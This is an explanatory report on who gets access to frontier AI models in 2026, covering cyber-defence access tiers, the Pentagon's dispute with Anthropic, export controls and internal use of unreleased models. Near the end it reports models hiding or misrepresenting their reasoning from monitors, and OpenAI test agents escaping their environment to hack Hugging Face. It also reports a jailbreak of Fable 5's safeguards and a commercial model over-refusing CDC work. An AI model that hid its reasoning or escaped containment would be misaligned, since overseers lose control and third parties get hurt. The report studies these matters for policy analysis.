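| Permitted work | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and bank transfers |
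| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews take longer | None |

Defense applicants must prove their identity, describe their work and confirm that they protect their accounts properly. Red Team applicants must also run background checks, use devices their organisation controls, and show evidence such as professional certificates or a test report. By default, the company stores what customers send to look for misuse. It forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

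Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Glasswing's members moved into this tier without a new review for current models. On 30 November, the company also opened Mythos 5.2 to approved American public-sector teams, including those whose work falls under the export rules for military goods, which once treated encryption as a munition.

### OpenAI and Google

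OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. On 30 April 2026, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders, according to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). OpenAI had just criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline quoted in the newsletter.

At first, OpenAI planned for thousands of verified users, while Anthropic started with about forty organisations beyond its named partners. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, observed that OpenAI's approach serves more defenders but makes vetting harder. Anthropic later narrowed the gap by opening its lowest tier to individuals. By November OpenAI also had a model called GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic listed it in a comparison table with a lower score than Mythos 5.2 on a test of simulated attacks, but the two companies used different tasks, so the scores don't show which model is stronger.

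Google let selected users try Gemini 4 Carbon before everyone else. On 28 October, while only those users had access, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first among all models. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 in stages. Early users' advantage shrinks once everyone else gets the model, whereas the public version of Mythos stays weaker in the restricted fields for as long as the safeguards last.

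### Schemes for deciding who gets what

Researchers had proposed something like these tiers in 2025, under the name differential access. They argued that companies concentrated on keeping dangerous abilities from attackers and neglected to get them to defenders. Their scheme has three approaches:

- Promote access, for low-risk abilities. The developer releases them widely and may pay defenders to adopt them.
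- Manage access, for riskier abilities. The developer checks identities, monitors use and gives priority to people whose work protects others, such as software suppliers.
- Deny by default, for the most dangerous abilities. Only a few carefully vetted defenders get them.

The choice depends on how much harm the model could do, how well a defender can keep it secure, and how many people depend on that defender. Mythos Preview was a clear case of deny by default. The verification programme is managed access, and Anthropic sells Fable to anyone for ordinary programming. One model can therefore fall under different approaches depending on the customer and the task. The 2025 scheme also came with a warning that fits Glasswing, which is that a developer may leave defenders worse off if it keeps a model from too many of them, because attackers can steal the model or build their own.

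The scheme leaves the decision to the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes taking it away from developers and sorting systems into three tiers. Anyone could use the learning tier, users of the research and development tier would have to register and identify themselves, and only vetted organisations could use the frontier tier. An assessor would rate each system on its capability, its ability to act without supervision, the stakes in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of these ratings would decide the tier, so a developer couldn't get a powerful system into the learning tier by calling it educational.

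Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define the tiers and oversee access. They concede that developers work faster when they classify their own models, but point out that nobody then checks the result. Speed could be a serious problem for their plan. Anthropic released a public version nine weeks after Mythos Preview, so an institute that needed three months for each decision would still have been examining the old model when the new one came out.

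### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

The case for choosing users assumes that defenders would do more good with a model like Mythos than attackers would do harm. There is strong evidence that defenders can find flaws with it. Some of Glasswing's members reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen reviewed eight systems in twelve days, which the firm says would have taken a larger team several months. These figures come from the participants, but software maintainers have repaired the flaws that Anthropic published as examples in April.

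An outside count suggests that repairing the flaws has gone badly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracks Anthropic's published results. By 9 November, Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed. Two months earlier, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes, so Anthropic had added nearly 800 findings for each new fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they didn't consider the reported problems vulnerabilities. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has an interest in the subject, but it used Anthropic's own numbers.

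Those numbers probably understate the repairs. The count includes only 37,966 flaws, so it omits at least 91,000 of the members' 129,000, along with any repairs to them. Garrity also noted that the company didn't update its public ledger from May until early September. Repairs do lag, though. Anthropic itself called checking, reporting and repairing flaws the bottleneck in June, and the experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* did the same in October.

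The delay in repairs is itself dangerous, because the findings kept secret in the meantime add up to a large list of possible ways into other people's software. A spy agency or a criminal would want that list, which held about 30,600 findings in November.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and presented this as a sign that the project had achieved little. It could equally mean that the head start is working, because attackers can't make much use of a flaw that defenders have already closed. We can't tell which reading is right without knowing what attackers would have done with the model, and the restriction stops anyone from observing that. The evidence shows that vetted users find flaws much faster than before, but not yet that they stay ahead of attackers.

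The head start won't last long either. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Some might publish their models for anyone to download. Toh and Jain cite research in which people removed the safety training from a downloadable model with less than $200 of computing.

### Objections to letting companies choose

Applicants don't always learn why a company turned them down. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a user with a Korean identity card wrote that the system would not start checking his documents, and that support staff could not override the result or share the criteria. Companies have some reason to keep their criteria secret, since a full list of warning signs would help impostors avoid detection.

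Anthropic publishes more. Besides the conditions for each tier, it listed in October the reasons it might refuse an organisation, including the nature of the organisation's work, doubts about its identity, and laws in its country that could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. These concerns are sensible but leave a lot to judgement, and the company warns that even an applicant who meets the listed conditions may be refused.

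OpenAI told another applicant that its programme "does not support retries or appeals", as quoted in the thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. In a third thread, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, an approved user lost access when his subscription lapsed and couldn't get it back after he paid again. A few complaints don't show how common such failures are. Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days, though the new application goes to the same company that refused the last one. One of OpenAI's unhappy customers praised Anthropic's process as clear and smooth. Anthropic also reserves the right to withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies.

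Another complaint is that the programmes favour large firms. Glasswing's named partners were mostly very large companies, and two of them, Amazon and Google, were already major investors in Anthropic. The partners had months to repair their products with a tool that smaller competitors couldn't use. They also signed confidentiality terms. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the partners had asked for these because they feared becoming targets, and that the company had since changed the terms to let them share findings with other firms, regulators and the press.

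Still, some evidence points away from favouritism. Anthropic gave Mythos to Google, which sells rival AI models, and would hardly have done so if it mainly wanted to hold back competitors. Small firms have gained access too. Escape, a security company, announced that it had joined both OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes in the same month. A small testing firm can qualify for the Red Team tier with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Anthropic has also set up a $35 million fund to provide free use to groups that repair open-source software, and has said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need the most advanced tools.

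Governments have less power over access to AI models than they are used to having. Wondrasek (2026), in *Anthropic's Two-Tier AI Strategy and the Governance Questions That Follow*, writes that Anthropic at first left out ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and that ENISA negotiated for several weeks before getting access around 1 June. He stresses that the agency could ask for the model but had no legal means to demand it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) and Techzine both repeat a Financial Times report that ENISA and NATO received access, so ENISA's access is well supported. The weeks of negotiation are plausible but rest on Wondrasek's article, which was written for a software firm's website. He also wrongly writes that Fable redirects requests silently, whereas Anthropic says it notifies users.

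The current rules create a similar dependence without any negotiation. If a Portuguese electricity company wants to test its own grid under Specialized Access, an American company and the American government will review its application together. Anthropic says it is working with that government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. When it launched Glasswing in April, it suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might be ideal for running such work in the medium term. Six months later, it moved Glasswing's members into a programme it runs itself.

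## What happens when a government both limits and uses an AI model?

AI companies made most of the access decisions described so far, but the US government intervened three times in the first half of 2026. In March, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, and later that month officials pressed OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 from most customers. Meanwhile, other officials were using or testing some of these companies' most powerful models.

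### The quarrel over terms of use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, later got its own versions, called Claude Gov. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude for things it forbade ordinary customers to do, including offensive hacking. It kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

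In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, one on weapons and one on surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what a government could learn about its citizens. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the demand.

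Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused to provide Claude without the limits. Alternatively, he might force it to do so under the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government. The threats contradict each other, because using the label implies that a product is too dangerous to buy, while invoking the Act implies that the government can't do without it.

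Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though he gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

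The official reasons came afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company was "increasingly hostile" in the press, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to press reports, that operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the label was applied that the company had no objection to that use.

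Michael later gave the court a more specific complaint. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. No commander could sensibly rely on a tool under that condition. But if that was the problem, the Pentagon could have solved it by buying from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

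### The NSA and Mythos

Within weeks of the label, part of the Pentagon was reportedly using Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos Preview, which the company was then sharing with selected defenders through Project Glasswing. In April, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cited two unnamed sources who said that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had the model. One of them said that others in the department were using it too. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA didn't respond.

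*Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) says the Financial Times reported in June that Anthropic engineers were working directly with NSA officials and helping them build custom applications for offensive hacking. According to Tom's Hardware, the newspaper's sources expected Mythos to help the agency break into networks in countries such as China and Iran, but didn't know whether the engineers were assisting with any active operation.

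Named sources confirmed less. Michael said at a public conference that Anthropic would not be a Pentagon vendor, but called Mythos a "national security moment", MeriTalk reported. Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic's Mythos A 'National Security Moment'* reports that he told CNBC the NSA and the Commerce Department were evaluating all frontier models, including Chinese ones. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Reportedly Broke Into NSA Classified Systems During Test*, Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, reportedly said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during a test. This account has passed through several people and may have lost some qualifications.

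The firmest evidence is in the court record, where Anthropic stated that it had given government partners access to Mythos and was in frequent contact with several agencies about how to use it. The government didn't rebut this. Together, these sources make it very likely that the NSA had the model, but how the agency used it is much less certain.

Michael's distinction between the vendor and the model has some merit. An agency that uses Mythos to find weak points in its own networks depends on the company less than a commander who plans an operation with Claude, because a sudden shutdown would only interrupt the search. But the memo had also warned of hidden biases and backdoors in a model controlled by a "hostile party". An agency that believed this would be unlikely to give the model access to its classified systems or invite the company's engineers in.

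### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. The older law, usually cited as Section 3252, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its national security systems, and companies can challenge its use in an ordinary federal court. The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives a company 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), according to Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026).

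*Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) predicted in early March that the designation would quickly fail in court, which proved half right. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the Section 3252 label, the government-wide ban and the contractor ban. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the label under the 2018 law (order reproduced in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The judges weighed a contained financial loss for one company against having a court manage how the military buys AI during a war.

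Lin made her decision final on 27 August, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government had by then retreated from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. A model delivered to the Pentagon doesn't change on its own, and the company can't alter it or shut it down. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its case rested on whether it could trust Anthropic. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. Her evidence included the government's talks with Anthropic about Mythos and an email in which Michael told Amodei "I think we are very close here", sent the day after the Pentagon had formally declared the company a risk.

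The D.C. Circuit upheld the other label on 25 September by two votes to one. The outcomes differed partly because the laws are worded differently. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law covers "any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, and the majority held that no bad motive is necessary. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the lack of a remote off-switch wasn't decisive, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the danger that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down in the middle of an operation.

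The two courts reached opposite conclusions on free speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI regulation. That refusal explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude and remove it from its systems, which was the question before the D.C. Circuit. It doesn't explain an order that forbade a contractor to use Claude for unrelated civilian work, and Lin was also reviewing that order. The two judgments are therefore easier to reconcile than they first appear, though the courts still disagree about the motive.

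Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, concluded from the words around "manipulate" in the law, such as "sabotage", that it means deliberate deception. Anthropic, however, had stated its limits openly. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had supported Anthropic in court, objects that the ruling also leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, CCIA, 2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's main competitors, had also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacities.

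On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in mid-November. The company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them, but it cannot enforce the wider bans.

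### A directive on a Friday afternoon

Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive used export controls to bar every foreign national from both, and by late that evening nobody could use either model. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) gives the fullest account of that day.

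The directive applied the deemed-export rule, which covers foreigners inside the country, to an AI model. Officials can enforce that rule for design files because employers know who their staff are and can lock the files away. Kahn reports that the directive covered foreigners abroad, foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees.

An online service generally doesn't know its users' citizenship. Anthropic said it had hundreds of millions of customers, so to comply and stay open it would have had to check all their passports in one evening. Business customers are even harder to check because one account covers many people. If one worker in twenty is a foreign national, a firm with 100 randomly chosen employees has only a 0.6 percent chance (0.95^100) of having none, so nearly every such firm would have had to screen its staff before using the model again. Anthropic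 also had to keep its own foreign engineers away from a system that some of them may have helped to run. The company argued that the scope of the directive left it no choice but to disable the models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The government's reason is known mainly through Anthropic. The company wrote that the letter gave no specific details, but that officials had told it they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Only those safeguards kept anyone with an account from using the hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and unlocked those abilities in only one specific instance. It added that the same trick drew similar answers from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government hadn't restricted. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and outsiders can't judge the two positions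 without seeing the technique.

The directive's nationality rule was an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because it would have let an American criminal keep using the flawed model while barring a British hospital's security team. The shutdown closed the hole for everyone, but only because the rule was impossible to apply as written. Officials may have chosen export controls because they had no other quick tool. The Commerce Department can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, without first publishing a rule, and the 2018 export-control statute exempts such decisions from most ordinary lawsuits against federal agencies.

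Reactions to the directive were mixed. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution, and noted that the administration favoured selling advanced AI chips to China. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected it to drive Chinese-born researchers in American laboratories back to China. The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed the company: "If you describe your product as a munition in every press release," he wrote, a government will eventually believe it. But he also noted that the limits on encryption in the 1990s had mostly failed.

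The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored both models.

It's unclear whether government users kept access during those 18 days. Anthropic said it had disabled the models for all users and mentioned no exception for agencies. But the directive didn't apply to American citizens, so it gave the company no legal reason to cut off an NSA analyst. Access would have depended more on where the model ran than on the directive. Anthropic can switch off a model that runs on computers it controls, but the evidence in Lin's case shows that it can't reach a Claude model once the Pentagon has a copy on its own systems. If the NSA had its own copy of Mythos, it could have kept using it. The agency's reported access was also to Mythos Preview, an earlier model than the two the directive covered.

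### About twenty approved customers

While Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. The administration pressed OpenAI to start with a small group, and from 26 June only about 20 government-approved organisations could use the model. OpenAI said this was not its preferred way to release models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. In early July, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to everyone that Thursday, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*.

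A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official rejected the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how to release their models. The official cited the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order covers early government access to new AI models and calls for release standards, but it bars any mandatory federal licence or approval before release. Companies can therefore choose whether to let officials test a model early.

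The limit on GPT-5.6 was formally voluntary. OpenAI could have released the model on 26 June without breaking any rule that the White House acknowledged. But by then its closest competitor, Anthropic, had spent two weeks with its best products switched off, under a power that the June order hadn't touched. The order forbids officials to require approval before a release, and the directive against Anthropic came three days after a release. OpenAI therefore had a good reason to ask officials what they wanted before releasing its own model. OpenAI also said that it and the government were working before the standards that the order called for were finished, so neither side could cite a test that GPT-5.6 had to pass.

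Planet Labs had been in a similar position in the spring, when it withheld its pictures of the Iran war after what it described as a government request. Such requests let the government avoid justifying an order and let the company avoid a public fight with a customer and regulator. The roughly 20 organisations approved to use the new frontier model also benefited, since they had it for about two weeks while their competitors waited.

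### How the three compare

| | Supply-chain label | Export directive | GPT-5.6 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Two procurement laws; one label survives | Export controls | None; a request |
| Notice | Three-day ultimatum; formal notice after the public announcement | Hours at most | Came before the public release, so no one lost a model already in use |
| Stated reason | Anthropic might disable or alter Claude | A way around Fable 5's safeguards, by Anthropic's account | Further testing, as far as reports show |
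| People shut out | The Pentagon and contractors working on its systems | Foreign nationals on paper, everyone in practice | All but about 20 organisations |
| Government's own use | NSA reportedly used Mythos Preview | Unclear | Commerce Department tested the model |
| Duration | Since 3 March, with no end date | 18 days | About two weeks |
| Review | Two federal courts | Few grounds for a lawsuit | No order to challenge |

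Anthropic's lawsuits were the slowest of the three procedures, but they gave the public the most information. They forced the government to hand over its memo and emails and to defend its reasoning, which changed as the case went on. Even so, Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it received one notice on 4 March and the determination behind it only on 19 March. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Pentagon turned down the company's request for reconsideration on 3 June, and that the company complained the government should have told it sooner. The D.C. Circuit held that any mistake over notice was harmless, because Anthropic had by then made its arguments and lost.

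The two limits imposed in June ended within three weeks, before a court could have done much about them. That was better for customers than a label with no end date. The quick end also means no judge has decided whether Commerce may use export controls to take a public AI model off the market, so officials could try it again on the same terms.

### What the government has done since

The administration has made its position in the Pentagon dispute general policy. A presidential memorandum on AI in national security requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, according to an analysis by Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations. Together with the September ruling, the memorandum puts pressure on every supplier that wants to set conditions. A company that sells to both the public and the government can now lose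 its federal business for applying the same safeguards to both.

Outside the Pentagon, officials and companies have worked more closely together. The government now helps vet users of Anthropic's most sensitive access tier, and the company opened Mythos 5.2 to public-sector teams while the Pentagon's label was still in force. The NSA's disputed request for a pause in code-breaking research, if it happened as reported, was more like the GPT-5.6 limit than the June directive, because neither the request nor the limit had published terms.

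### Should a government have these powers?

Anthropic accepts part of the case for government limits. In its protest against the June directive, the company wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company earns money from a release while other people bear much of the harm, so it may release too early even if it means well. Officials may also know things that the company doesn't, such as which foreign intelligence service is trying to exploit a weakness. They sometimes have to act fast, too. If a jailbreak really did give users the full abilities of Mythos, they would have kept that access throughout a month of hearings.

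There is also a democratic argument, which Hegseth made in cruder terms when he attacked "unelected tech executives". Elected governments, unlike their suppliers, answer to voters for how they fight wars. A country whose army depends on one company's model has given that company influence over its defence, whatever the terms of the contract. Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* that Michael recalled a "whoa moment" when defence leaders saw how indispensable Anthropic had become and what they stood to lose. Safeguards can also interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main American public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

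These are good arguments for letting the Pentagon choose other suppliers, which Lin agreed it could do, but they don't justify a ban on a contractor's unrelated business or a label meant for saboteurs. The democratic argument also applies to both of Anthropic's limits. Voters can hold a government to account for surveillance only if they know about it, and domestic surveillance is usually secret.

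The strongest objection to how officials used these powers is that they had a stake in each decision. The government wanted fewer limits on its own use of Claude and tighter limits on everyone else's use of Mythos. Those aims can be consistent, since states often hold weapons that they forbid to private citizens, but they make it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials were judging a danger or acting on a customer's grievance. Some people read the June directive as a further attempt to punish Anthropic. The limit on OpenAI two weeks later counts against that reading, because OpenAI had taken the Pentagon contract that Anthropic lost over its terms and still had to hold back its model.

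A body that tested models without buying them would remove much of the doubt. The Commerce Department's testing centre comes closest, but it belongs to the department that issued the June directive, and it has no published standard. Several bills in Congress would give a regulator explicit power to block a dangerous model. Until one passes, officials who find a serious flaw in a public model can either ask the company to act, which it may refuse to do, or use an export rule, which in June shut out the Americans it was supposed to protect.

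## How do AI companies use models they have not released?

All three government interventions concerned models that customers already had or were about to get. A company's own staff start using a model earlier, without needing permission from anyone outside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) counts a model as internally deployed once it does useful work for its developer, even if the public has never heard of it.

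### Between first use and release

Before a release, some staff test the new model for dangerous abilities and build the safeguards that will apply to customers. Meanwhile, engineers immediately start using it to write and check code, and researchers use it to run experiments and monitor training, including its successor's. Dario Amodei has said that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude".

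Staff often work with a different version from the one customers eventually get. Companies keep "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. An internal model may also have permission to read the company's private code, start training runs and give instructions to other AI systems. These permissions make it more useful than the public version, and more dangerous if something goes wrong.

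Outsiders can rarely tell exactly how long a company uses a model internally before releasing it. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview before the company's partners did, so they were at least nine weeks ahead of the public.

Government testing could lengthen the wait. Under President Trump's executive order of June 2026, companies can let officials examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026), an academic research group. If a company used all 30 days and then limited access to partners for nine weeks, the public would get the model 93 days after officials first saw it. Companies may also need longer to build safeguards as their models become more capable. A company with a narrow lead also has a commercial reason to keep its best model for its own products.

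### How much work the models do

Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Amodei had earlier put the share of AI-generated code at about 90 percent, which suggests that the figure depends on what one counts. Neither number measures AI's share of the work, since deciding what to build can take longer than writing the code. Quartz (2026) reported that in March Anthropic asked 130 employees to compare their output with AI to what it would be without it. The median answer was about four times as much, but the employees were guessing at how they would have worked without a tool they used every day.

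OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compares how long the company's agents ran with how long its research staff worked. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps. Until June 2026 they ran for less time in total than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Running time is a poor measure of results, because an agent can spend eight hours on something a person would finish in one.

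Some of the September evidence is indirect, which makes it more persuasive. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also fell in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people.

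### OpenAI's November figures

On 18 November, OpenAI updated its measurements of how often its agents complete tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. These figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which also reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded in 79 percent of attempts to monitor training runs for problems but only 25 percent of attempts to write the code that runs models for users.

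In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the classifier can't judge 30 of 100 tasks, for example, and 32 of the other 70 succeed, the reported success rate is 46 percent, but the true rate could be anything from 32 to 62 percent. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, and EconoTimes does not describe how the new method treats uncertain cases.

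OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise may not come entirely from better agents. For example, at the rates above, agents would succeed on 52 percent of tasks if half were monitoring and half were writing the code that serves users. If researchers learned to give agents four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the success rate would rise to 68 percent with no improvement in the agents.

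The percentages cover only work that someone chose to delegate. In the September data, high-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents produced, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. For this reason, OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measurements. If agents did 60 percent of a project four times as fast and people did the rest at the old speed, the project would take 0.4 + 0.6/4 = 0.55 of the original time, so research would go about 1.8 times as fast.

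OpenAI's researchers use AI agents heavily. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at the prices customers pay, up from about $600 in mid-August, though part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models. To match that use over 250 working days, a university would have to spend $600,000 a year on each researcher, and it could not buy the unreleased models at all. OpenAI also asked its researchers, hypothetically, what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its staff.

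All these numbers come from companies that sell AI agents and benefit when people think the agents work well. The numbers also cover the companies' AI tools as a whole, so they don't show how much the unreleased models contribute.

### Proofs from models nobody else can use

Outsiders can see more of this use in mathematics, because they can check a proof without access to the model that found it. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with an unreleased "research" version of Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios article (Mills, 2026), reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs.

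An OpenAI model had already disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem in May. The problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. OpenAI's *Milestone* page credits the disproof to "an OpenAI model" without naming it, so the model may have been one the public could use.

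These results are strong evidence that the companies have abilities they don't sell. Mathematicians everywhere can use a published proof, even if the model that produced it is private. But the company chooses which problems the model works on, and it can keep the results private too, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the weaknesses their unreleased models found in cryptography.

### Should the strongest models stay inside?

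On 24 November Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff had found the stronger models difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Researchers used to catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or produce a misleading version of it.

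Staff at AI companies disagree about what to do with future frontier models. Some want to keep them for internal use only, some think the safety problems can be fixed, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Companies could also sell scientific or business products built on a model without giving customers the model itself. Anthropic already sells Mythos this way through Claude Security.

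The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people can't show how opinion divides in companies with thousands of employees. But neither company denied the account. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even when that was costly.

Like Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers, a safety researcher who fears misuse and an executive who wants to keep the model from competitors would both have reason to support a policy of internal use only. The employees who spoke to Axios, however, feared that the profit motive would lead executives to release unsafe models.

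An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An attack in July 2026 supports this. Agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open AI models. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an operation by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards it builds into its public models, and that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

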